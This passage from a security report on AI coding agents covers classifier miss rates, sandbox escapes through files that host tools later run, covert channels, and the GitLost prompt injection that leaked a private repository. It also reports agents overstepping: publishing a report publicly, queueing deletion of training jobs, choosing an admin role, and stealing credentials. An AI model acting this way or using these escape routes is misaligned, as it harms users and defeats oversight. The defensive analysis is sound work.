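| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary interruptions but roughly triples the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, about nine misses in 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

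Miss rates also vary greatly with the actions tested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the resulting unsafe actions. One reason is that edits to project files never reach the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the two figures contradictory.

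Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users picked their own mode, so differences in their work may account for some of that gap. The company Trajectory Labs also ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of that result, because the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode off.

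By then Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that it improves on constant permission prompts, but noted that it let through 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent testing. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, had reported in July 2026 that hostile text in code under review could still make agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's commands when approval was automatic.

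### What happens over many attempts

A low miss rate can still add up to a high chance of harm. Let p be the probability that a supervisor misses one harmful attempt, and suppose that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. The supervisor then stops all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, (0.999)^1,000 is about 0.37, so P is about 63%. The next table adds two of Anthropic's published miss rates.

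| Miss rate p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Here n is the number of harmful attempts. Most sessions probably contain none, but a company that runs thousands of agents will still accumulate harmful attempts, and an attacker can cause them on purpose.

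Real attempts are rarely independent, because the supervisor's misses tend to share a cause. In an extreme case, one attack in 1,000 always gets past the supervisor and the other 999 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent, but an attack that works once works every time. The expected number of successes is 1 in both cases, but dependence concentrates the harm in rare runs of losses instead of frequent single ones.

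Such a shared cause exists wherever approvers judge only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another, the project's build instructions make the identical command delete the source code and its history. An approver that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases, so neither repeating the check nor adding a second approver of the same kind helps.

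Wu and colleagues built a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace, judges the observed effects, and discards them if they are harmful. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this system, against at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the result is better evidence about the method than about Anthropic's own error rate. The system also depends on the copy having no network access, because nobody can roll back data that has already left it.

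In Anthropic's study of testers, the testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands on average, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors were independent of the classifier's, but they caught six. A person who reviews what the classifier has passed therefore adds less protection than the two separate rates imply.

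The miss rate can also rise from one attempt to the next, when a reviewer gets tired or an attacker learns from each refusal. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 9.5% if p is exactly 0.1%, but 5.8% if p is 0.06%, which also rounds to 0.1%, so we can't tell from these figures whether adapting helped the attackers.

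Repetition affects an enforced limit differently. If q is the probability that the limit contains a flaw the agent could exploit, the agent's chance of getting through can't exceed q however many times it tries, because every attempt fails if there is no flaw. More attempts and more capable models do raise the chance of finding a flaw that exists. Once the agent finds one, it can exploit it every time until someone repairs it, and each change to the configuration may introduce another. Still, a designer can look for flaws before any attack begins, and one repair protects against all later attempts of the same kind.

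### Where the boundaries failed

Several of the failures Anthropic describes came from limits that worked as built but were in the wrong place. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could make it run code. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore end up running the stranger's code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the project before reading or running anything from it. The Transformers library had a milder version of the same flaw, in which it saved a model's Python files before asking for consent.

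Cowork leaked data through Anthropic's own service, which its egress proxy had to allow because the product can't work without it. That service also stores files for anyone who has an account. A malicious document in the user's folder steered Claude into uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination address was approved. The designers had accounted for the sandbox's access to the service but overlooked what could be reached through it.

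Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available at that domain. Its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to the current session. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, because the proxy now checks whose authority a request carries as well as the name of its destination. Anthropic put the new check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that took full control of the virtual machine could therefore interfere with the check.

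In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's employees by persuading a colleague to paste a set of instructions into Claude Code. The instructions looked like routine work but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a supervisor that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. The runs also show that repeated attempts can be far from independent, since whatever let the first one through let nearly all the others through. When the team discussed the prompt on the company's internal chat, someone noticed that other agents read those messages, so the team added a marker to detect whether any of them picked up the prompt.

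Anthropic believes that only a limit on files or egress would have stopped that theft. The Claude Code sandbox starts with no approved domains, but it lets commands read most credential files unless the user blocks access to those files. Anthropic now offers an intermediate option called masking. A command inside the sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the real credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value when the command contacts a host approved for that credential. The command can use the credential without holding it, but masking does not check what the command uses it for.

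Isolation also made supervision harder. Many companies run software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack, but it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export a record of events afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Cloud sessions have the same problem because they run on machines the customer doesn't control.

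The established components held up across the three products, including the virtual machine software and the container system. The proxy that failed was Anthropic's own. Attackers have tested the widely used components for years, so a company with limited review time should spend most of it on its own code.

### What a limit can't judge

An enforced limit determines which operations are possible, but it doesn't assess whether a permitted operation is a good idea. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that isolation restricts where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does with the access a user has granted. For example, a user who connects an email account so that Claude can answer messages also makes it possible for Claude to send a confidential file to the wrong person.

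Anthropic gives three examples from inside the company of actions by Claude that auto mode stopped. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

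Tighter limits would have prevented some of this. For instance, an administrator could give the agent an account that can't assign powerful roles. The training jobs are harder to protect this way, because an engineer who manages a cluster has to be able to stop jobs on it, and stopping an abandoned job is the same operation as stopping a valuable one. To separate the two, a limit would have to take into account which jobs the engineer meant. That information is in the conversation, where a supervisor can use it. For example, Anthropic's classifier compares the deletion of branches on a shared server with what the user asked for, and blocks it if the request was only to clean up old branches.

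Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage from harmful actions the classifier misses, and the classifier is there to catch harmful actions that the sandbox has to allow. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises customers to review Claude's actions themselves. People approved most dangerous commands when answering a long run of routine prompts, but users who had a whole plan to consider turned down more than a third. People seem to review actions best when they do it rarely. Cowork applies this to permanent file deletion, which Claude must ask about first in every approval mode.

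## Files that a sandboxed coding agent writes and the host later runs

On the example laptop, a task runner outside the sandbox executes commands that the agent has written into a project file. Widely used products have had the same weakness. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways past the restrictions on four coding tools: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; OpenAI's Codex; and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents, published the study in July 2026 after several months of testing. In four of the seven cases, the agent never left its sandbox. It wrote files in the project, which the sandbox permitted, and another program on the developer's computer ran them or followed their settings.

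### Three layers of a boundary

Cohen and colleagues divide the sandbox boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox do with the files it writes. A sandbox's settings control the first two, but the third depends on other software on the computer, which those settings don't list.

A modern editor automatically looks for Python installations, checks the project's Git repository for changes, starts tasks when a folder opens and runs hooks when an agent finishes its turn. In each case, it reads project files to find out what to run. Developers value this because a project can bring its own build and test instructions to every colleague's machine. But this design assumes that a person wrote those instructions and that colleagues reviewed them. An agent can now write them in seconds, possibly because of text it read on a web page.

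The graph of reach shows what follows. Let W be the set of files that the agent A can write. For each file f in W, let C(f) be the set of programs outside the sandbox that run f or take commands from it. Then

R(A) ⊇ D(A) ∪ ⋃ { {c} ∪ R(c) : f ∈ W, c ∈ C(f) }.

The agent's reach, R(A), includes every host program that runs files the agent writes, and everything that program can reach. Installing an editor extension can therefore extend that reach without any change to the sandbox.

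Commey measured this effect independently of Pillar. Eight of the 74 attacks Commey tested planted a file for the developer's own tools to run later. An ordinary sandbox around the agent's commands stopped 18 of the 74 attacks but none of those eight, which all succeeded once the developer ran the planted files outside the sandbox.

### The seven findings

| Product | Artifact or service | Consumer outside the sandbox | Mistaken assumption | Fix |
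|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS service that starts applications | The same service | The list of forbidden operations covered every way out | None reported |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop's background service | The same service | Restricting the agent also restricts the services it can contact | Cursor 3.0.0; Codex denies the connection unless the user allows it; none reported for Gemini CLI |
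| Cursor | Program files in a Python environment | The editor's Python extension | Project files do nothing outside the sandbox | Cursor 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings stored under an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | Git settings always have the same name | Cursor 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Git settings, altered by a command meant for viewing changes | Git, when the user next compares versions | A command that displays information can't write files | Codex 0.95.0 |
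| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook engine | Another product's settings are ordinary project data | Cursor 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Task settings | The editor's task runner | The list of protected files was complete | None reported |

Pillar's summary and some news reports, such as Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, describe the Docker finding as fixed, but the advisory they rely on covers only Cursor. Google rated both Antigravity findings hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

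The version number of the fix for the Python finding can also mislead. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists version 3.1.2 as the fix. Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) notes that Cursor released 3.1.2 on an older release line in July, four days after version 3.11. An automated check that compares version numbers would pass 3.11, which has the higher number but predates the fix.

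### Incomplete lists of forbidden operations

Antigravity's macOS sandbox profile allowed every operation it did not explicitly forbid, although macOS profiles can instead deny by default. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an escape that ran code outside the sandbox by combining operations the profile had left allowed. Apple had fixed the underlying macOS weakness in 2023, but the fix had no effect under a profile this permissive.

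The task-settings finding has a similar cause. Antigravity blocked its agent from changing certain files in the editor's settings folder, but its list of blocked files omitted the one that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026) argues in *A time bomb in .vscode* that adding this file would still leave other omissions for someone to find. Other products have similar trouble with lists. In 10 of 11 popular open-source coding agents, the security company Adversa AI bypassed filters that check commands for dangerous patterns, according to *GuardFall and ShellSieve* (2026).

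A profile that forbids by default is safer because a missing rule breaks a feature instead of leaving a security hole. It also takes longer to write, and Lisichkin warns that developers may spend a week tracing unexplained hangs to a system service they forgot to permit.

### Configuration that acts as code

When a project opens in Cursor, the bundled Python extension searches it for Python environments and runs the interpreter in each one to learn its version, so an agent that can replace an interpreter can choose what the extension runs. Forbidding writes to folders with the usual environment names doesn't prevent this, because the extension recognises an environment by the files in it. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the extension ran planted programs from folders that looked like ordinary data and build output.

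Cursor made the same mistake about names with Git. It fixed an escape through Git settings in version 2.5, in February 2026 (Tenable, *CVE-2026-26268*, 2026). It needed another fix in 3.0.0 because its rule matched one file name, while Git lets a project keep those settings elsewhere and follows the project's pointer to them. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) concludes that a sandbox must protect whatever Git treats as settings, regardless of its name.

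Hooks are the clearest case, since their only purpose is to turn a setting into a command. Cursor accepted hooks written for Claude Code and ran them without separate approval. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) suggests this happened because developers tend to treat support for another product's format as harmless and apply their security rules only to their own formats. *CVE-2026-48124* (NVD, 2026) adds that a malicious project could already contain such hooks, so the attacker didn't need the agent to write them.

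Codex and Claude Code had a problem similar to Cursor's. Datadog Security Labs found that project files could start code in both tools before the user entered a first prompt. Codex asked for a separate review of hooks, but the review covered only the hook's definition, not the contents of any file the hook would run.

### Commands judged safe by name

Codex kept a list of Git commands that it considered read-only and ran them outside the sandbox without asking the user. One of these commands normally displays a past change, but it can also write a file, and an attacker could use the options that do this to alter the project's Git settings. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, points out that the approval prompt and the sandbox both relied on this list, so one wrong entry bypassed both. OpenAI released a fix four weeks after Pillar's report. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now checks these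 commands' options and settings as well as their names.

The underlying design remained after that fix. Users can write rules to allow commands, and OpenAI documents these rules as permission to run outside the sandbox. *ParseGap* (2026) tested a recent version of Codex in read-only mode, with user rules that allowed some common inspection tools by name. Codex ran those tools without a sandbox, and some could create files or start a program that the user had explicitly forbidden. Without such rules, 83 test cases ran inside the read-only sandbox, and none made a lasting change to any file.

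If a command is judged probably safe, that may justify skipping the approval prompt but not the sandbox, because a harmless command usually works just as well inside it.

### Privileged local services

Docker Desktop runs containers, which are isolated packages of software, and many developers keep it open all day. Its background service has far more access than a sandboxed agent and accepts commands from any program that can connect to it. *AI-Jail* (2026) notes the warning in Docker's documentation that only trusted users should control the service. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) used the service to reach the user's home folder from inside the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI.

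All three products had profiles that denied operations by default, so their agents could not use the route that worked on Antigravity. But a profile restricts only the operating-system requests made by the agent's own processes, not what a separate service does for the agent. Like Hardy's compiler, the service acts with its own authority, regardless of who is behind a request. Cohen and colleagues list other programs that could be used the same way, including package managers, cloud command-line tools and local databases.

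In response, AI-Jail, another sandbox for agents, disabled Docker access by default. This doesn't affect projects that don't use containers, but in others the agent needs Docker to build or test the software it is working on. A developer who turns access back on restores the whole attack route.

### What the study can and cannot show

The failures were real, since Cursor and OpenAI shipped fixes and Google classified its two as valid vulnerabilities. Different research teams have found them in different vendors' products. Techzine notes that the security company Cymulate described the same pattern earlier in 2026. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat presentation on a related weakness, reports flaws in at least 11 coding tools that let unintended commands past the tools' checks, including four flaws each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro.

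Operators can't use the study to estimate how common such failures are, because Pillar doesn't report how many of the boundaries it tested held or how much effort it spent on each product. Four of the seven findings affect Cursor, which could mean that Cursor was weaker or that the researchers examined it more closely. Pillar also gives no count to support its forecast of "thousands more to come". None of the seven accounts describes an attack on a real user.

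The conditions for an attack also vary. The Docker route needed Docker Desktop and network access for the agent. Codex's standard sandbox has network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) lists another Docker-related tool as a requirement for Cursor. The Antigravity profile mattered only if the user had switched off a stricter mode and let commands run without approval. Codex's list of trusted commands was active on every installation.

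It is also unknown how often a model would go along with the attack. Several of Pillar's demonstrations gave the agent the harmful instructions directly, because that is easier to reproduce than hiding them in a document. When Pillar reported the Codex flaw, the company that screens such reports for OpenAI couldn't reproduce it at first because the model refused. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so a designer has to plan for the model complying. That is right for deciding where to put a limit, but an operator estimating the risk still needs the refusal rate, which Pillar did not measure.

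Pillar sells a product that watches for programs running files that an agent wrote, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The vendors' fixes and Commey's tests independently support the diagnosis, but they don't show that Pillar's product is the best remedy.

### Blocking writes to configuration

Whatever the user configures, Cursor now protects the editor's settings folder, Git's hooks and main settings file, and hook settings in Claude Code's format. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives the full list. OpenAI keeps a project's Git folder read-only in Codex's default sandbox. The code editor Zed refuses all changes to Git's records from sandboxed commands, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. Making a commit changes those records, so a sandboxed agent in Zed can edit code but can't commit it.

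Rules based on file names also block harmless files. In *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache*, a Cursor user reports that uv, a common Python tool, would not start because its cache contains a `.gitignore` file, so the user had to approve every run by hand. Antigravity's sandbox blocked everything that a project tells Git to ignore, apparently to protect passwords. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user complains that this included the project's Python environment and installed packages.

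Unnecessary blocks weaken the sandbox boundary as well as slowing the work. As in Claude Code, a command that Cursor's sandbox blocks can run again outside it if a classifier approves, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Each unnecessary block therefore means that a classifier, rather than the sandbox's enforced limits, determines whether the command runs.

Cursor's agent can still change the folders that hold rules, commands and skills for later sessions. A malicious skill written there could influence a later agent, although that agent's shell commands would normally start in the sandbox too.

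### Running helpers under the agent's restrictions

A vendor can confine the programs that run the files instead of guessing which files are dangerous. Cohen recommends this for hooks, arguing that a hook should not offer an easier way to do something the agent would have needed approval to do. This also covers file names that nobody has thought of, because a planted program would gain no more access than the agent already had.

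Helpers are hard to confine because they often need that extra access. A Git extension uses the developer's credentials to fetch and send changes, and a hook may have to contact a company's build server. Confining either one breaks those functions until someone writes an exception. The editor's vendor also can't confine a terminal or a second editor that the developer opens on the same folder.

Vendors can instead switch off only the parts of a helper that run project-supplied code. Since June 2026, Codex has ignored such code when displaying changes to a project, according to *Codex CLI Command Safety* (2026). Developers lose any custom display the project had set up. Cohen suggests that the Git extension's automatic scans similarly disable a helper that speeds up Git's search for changed files. Scans of a very large project could become noticeably slower. For Python, the vendor could turn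 off the automatic search for an interpreter, so developers would have to select one themselves.

### Recording which files the agent wrote

Pillar's product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then ran something. It doesn't depend on a list of dangerous names, so it could reveal a program that the vendor overlooked. But it records execution only after the code has run. To prevent harm, the program that reads a file has to check where it came from and refuse to run it if the agent wrote it.

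macOS already does this in one place. It tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and the service that starts applications refuses to run tagged ones. Lisichkin's escape from Antigravity got past this check because some kinds of file can't carry the tag. Tags and records can also get lost when a developer copies a file or a colleague downloads the project onto another machine.

A strict rule about origin would be very disruptive, because an agent may have written most of the files in a project. Developers would see a warning nearly every time they ran their tests and would probably start to ignore it. Cohen's proposal for Git would be less disruptive because it adds a prompt only when a new repository appears. The editor would leave that repository alone until the user confirms it.

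### Isolating the whole editor

The most thorough remedy is to run the editor, its extensions and the agent together in a virtual machine or on a remote computer. If the editor or an extension then runs a planted file, it does so inside that machine, and the signing key and personal files stay outside it. Moving only the agent is not enough, because an editor on the laptop that opens the shared project folder will still run what the agent left there.

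This makes setup and maintenance harder for developers. Docker offers ready-made sandboxes for coding agents, but they don't load the user's personal settings from the host. *Cannot create Python venv or install packages inside new Docker Sandbox* describes a new sandbox in which a user could neither install Python packages nor create a Python environment. Anything the work requires, such as a test database or permission to upload code, also has to go inside the sandbox, where a planted program can use it.

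The isolation itself can have flaws. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop that let a malicious container control its background service without being given access to it. Docker Desktop's optional extra isolation didn't prevent this.

Cloning a Git repository out of the sandbox doesn't copy its local settings or hooks, so a file planted there stays in the sandbox. But task files and agent hooks are often ordinary project files, which Git copies with the code. A developer who then opens the project in an editor on their laptop may run them, unless a reviewer has read the configuration as carefully as the program.

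## GitHub's workflows that assume a compromised agent

Agents also work in build automation services such as GitHub Actions, where no developer is present to approve a command. A project's owner writes a workflow, a configuration file listing jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). The jobs typically test, build or release the software, and they run on a virtual machine called a runner.

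By default, everything in a workflow shares one trust domain, so its programs use the same files, secrets and network connection without checking one another. Tokens are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can read, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. This suits fixed scripts, because each step can use what earlier steps built and the owner can review every command in advance. An agent, however, picks its commands during the run, partly from text it has just read. Microsoft (2026) describes this change as a move from deterministic automation to a model in which natural language can act as an instruction. Anyone who can open an issue can therefore reach the agent, and through it everything on the runner.

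GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, adds agents to GitHub Actions but splits the trust domain. The owner describes a task in ordinary language, and a compiler turns it into a workflow with explicit permissions. The agent can be Claude, Codex or GitHub Copilot.

### What a compromised agent may try

GitHub assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely and run any code inside its container. *Security Architecture* lists four things such an attacker can be expected to try: reading or corrupting other components' data, communicating over unintended channels, misusing legitimate channels, and confusing the controlling software by departing from the expected workflow. Commey's broker is built on a similar assumption but can refer doubtful requests to a person, while GitHub's design has to work without anyone supervising the run.

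The trusted computing base is large, including the hardware, the kernel, the container software, the compiler, the owner's configuration and three privileged containers. GitHub excludes attacks on the hardware or on basic cryptography. It also excludes side channels, which reveal information through the way a program runs, such as how long it takes, and covert channels, which deliberately pass information through a mechanism not meant for communication.

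An agent can use something as simple as its choice of issue label as a covert channel. If it may attach any one of eight labels, each run can leak log₂ 8 = 3 bits of a secret. At that rate a 128-bit key takes 43 runs, which a busy repository might soon complete, while a 10-kilobyte file takes more than 26,000. The exclusion is therefore easier to accept if the agent never sees a key, and GitHub designed the system to keep keys away from it.

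### Three layers and three trusted containers

| Layer | What it controls | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate: virtual machine, kernel, containers | Which components can touch one another's memory, files and connections | Harm from flaws in the kernel, the container software or a trusted container |
| Configuration: compiler and settings | Which components exist, how they connect and which tokens each receives | Harm from settings that grant too much, or misuse of a permitted channel |
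| Planning: a sequence of stages | What each stage may do and which data passes to the next | Harm from broken isolation, or from a token that someone issued with too much access |

Each layer limits the damage when a layer above it fails. For example, if the planning layer lets a bad request through, the request still can't use a token that the configuration layer never supplied.

The first trusted container is a network firewall. It sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. Before the agent starts, the container drops the privilege it needs to change the network rules.

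The second is a proxy for the API through which the agent calls its language model. The proxy can hold the model provider's token, so the agent can send requests without seeing the token. GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't verify which program inside the agent's container is calling. Malicious code there could still use the model at the owner's expense, but it couldn't take the token elsewhere.

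The third is a gateway for tools, which starts each MCP server in a separate container and controls the credentials those servers use. It starts them through Docker's background service, which gave agents a way out of several local sandboxes in Pillar's study. Here the agent can contact the gateway but not the Docker service, so the gateway has to reject any request that would give the agent the service's powers. The gateway also restricts which tools each server offers, but an agent can still use a permitted tool inappropriately.

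Agents need compilers and other programs that the runner already has. Copying them all into the container would duplicate existing setup work and require more network access, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This keeps builds working, but a secret in a folder that GitHub didn't cover would remain readable.

### From a public issue to a pull request

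Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a public repository, and a workflow allows an agent to propose a fix. The first job checks whether the event and the person who triggered it are allowed to start the workflow. The next job disables mentions of other users in the issue's text, removes links to unapproved sites, converts web markup to plain text and cuts off very long submissions. Neither job removes a harmful request written in ordinary sentences.

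Integrity filtering addresses that problem by judging text on its source instead of its content. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes how the filter ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and last from people with no history in the project. The gateway removes anything below the workflow's threshold from tool results before they reach the model.

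In public repositories, the default threshold admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. A stranger's bug report falls below it, so a maintainer has to endorse the report with a label or an emoji reaction, or the owner has to lower the threshold. Endorsement requires someone to read each report first, which removes some of the benefit of automation. Lowering the threshold lets in text that the filter was meant to exclude. The filter also doesn't stop an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, because it will rank the attacker's comments as trustworthy.

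The agent then reads the code, runs tests and prepares a fix. It can read from GitHub but can't create the pull request itself. Instead, it submits the request to Safe Outputs, a component that stores it as an artifact until the agent has finished. A cleaning step searches the run's files for exact matches of known secret values and masks them, so it would miss a secret that the agent had rewritten in another form.

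GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that a separate job checks the stored request and the code change for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, this job uses the same AI engine as the main workflow, so the two may share blind spots, as the testers and classifier did in Anthropic's study. If the check finds a threat or fails to finish, the workflow stops without writing anything. Owners can add conventional scanners or switch the check off.

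Fixed rules then limit which kinds of change the agent may request and how many. An owner might allow three pull requests per run. If the request passes, a new job with write permission creates the pull request, which a maintainer can accept or reject.

| Stage | Credentials in use | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the event and cleaning the text | The workflow's own access to GitHub | The workflow's jobs; the agent hasn't started |
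| Reading issues and code | A GitHub token for reading | The GitHub tool server, which the gateway starts |
| Running the agent | The model provider's token | The API proxy; the agent's container has no token |
| Checking the proposed change | Access to a model, with no permission to write | The detection job |
| Creating the pull request | Permission to write code and pull requests | A separate job, after the agent has stopped |
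| Merging the change | A maintainer's account | The maintainer |

The agent never holds a token, and write permission becomes available only after the agent has stopped. However, the agent can ask the tool server to read anything the server's token can access.

### GitLost

Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, tested this arrangement and published the result on 6 July 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could reply with a public comment, and had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

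The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi found a change in wording that made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. An attacker would not have needed an account in the organisation or any programming skill.

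Most of the design worked as GitHub intended. The agent never held the GitHub token. As MCP Directory's *GitLost* points out, an MCP server leaked the data. In GitHub's design, such a server runs outside the agent's container with its own credentials. The firewall had no unusual destination to block because the data left through GitHub itself. The owner had allowed comments as an output, and a search for leaked passwords finds nothing in an ordinary text file.

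The token's scope determined how much the attacker could obtain. The next table assumes that the agent complies fully with the attacker, who can read only public repositories.

| What the token can read | Where the agent can post | Private content the attacker can obtain this way |
|---|---|---|
| The public repository only | A public comment | None |
| Every repository in the organisation | A public comment | Anything in any of the private repositories |
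| Every repository in the organisation | A comment in a private repository | None |

Restricting either the token's access or the outlet would have prevented the leak, even with the same model and the same malicious issue. Restricting the token's access is safer because it also protects against leaks through outlets the owner has overlooked. However, an agent that can't read a company's other repositories can't check whether a bug in shared code affects them.

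GitHub could also enforce a rule about where private data may go. GitHub Next describes a scheme called decentralised information flow control, which attaches two sets of tags to every item. The secrecy tags S record which restricted sources an item came from, and the integrity tags I record how far the project trusts it. An agent A has its own secrecy tags and a minimum set of integrity tags. The rules are:

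- A may read an item d only if S(d) ⊆ S(A) and I(d) ⊇ I(A).
- A may write to a destination w only if S(w) ⊇ S(A) and I(w) ⊆ I(A).

Let p be the tag for the private repository. An agent that is allowed to read the repository has p in S(A). A public comment has no secrecy tags, so S(w) = ∅, and the second rule forbids the comment because S(w) doesn't contain p. But GitHub was enforcing only the integrity part of the scheme. By June 2026, before Noma's report, GitHub Next had acknowledged that the system recorded the movement of private data but didn't block it, and therefore couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

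If fully enforced, the rule as written would block every public comment by an agent that is allowed to read the private repository, even in runs where the agent never opens it. An owner would need separate workflows for answering the public and working on private code.

GitHub treated GitLost as a configuration problem. In early July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had neither fixed the code nor documented the problem. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not issued a security advisory or public statement. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also called the workflow misconfigured, but Forkast considered the architectural problem unresolved.

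GitHub's position fits its own documents, which list overly permissive settings as a way for the configuration layer to fail. But its threat model includes misuse of legitimate channels as one of four behaviors of a compromised agent, so GitLost is within its scope. The compiler already rejects some dangerous settings, such as direct write permission for the agent in strict mode. It could also reject, or at least flag, a workflow that lets an agent read strangers' text, access private repositories and post public comments.

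The demonstration proves that the leak is possible in such a workflow. It ran on repositories that Noma had set up, so it does not show how many organisations use the same settings.

### Novee's tests of three vendors' agents

A second set of results comes from Elad Meged of Novee Security, an automated security testing company, who attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. Meged used the configurations the vendors ship by default, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, so the owner's configuration can't explain the results. The attacks began with text any outsider could submit, such as an issue. Meged disclosed the findings in July 2026 and presented the details at the Black Hat conference in August.

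The table combines accounts from *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) and *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026).

| Agent | Misplaced trust | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A safety check treated part of a command as harmless text, but another program interpreted it as something to run | Code ran on the runner, and GitHub and Anthropic credentials were exposed | Several patches, including removal of shell access |
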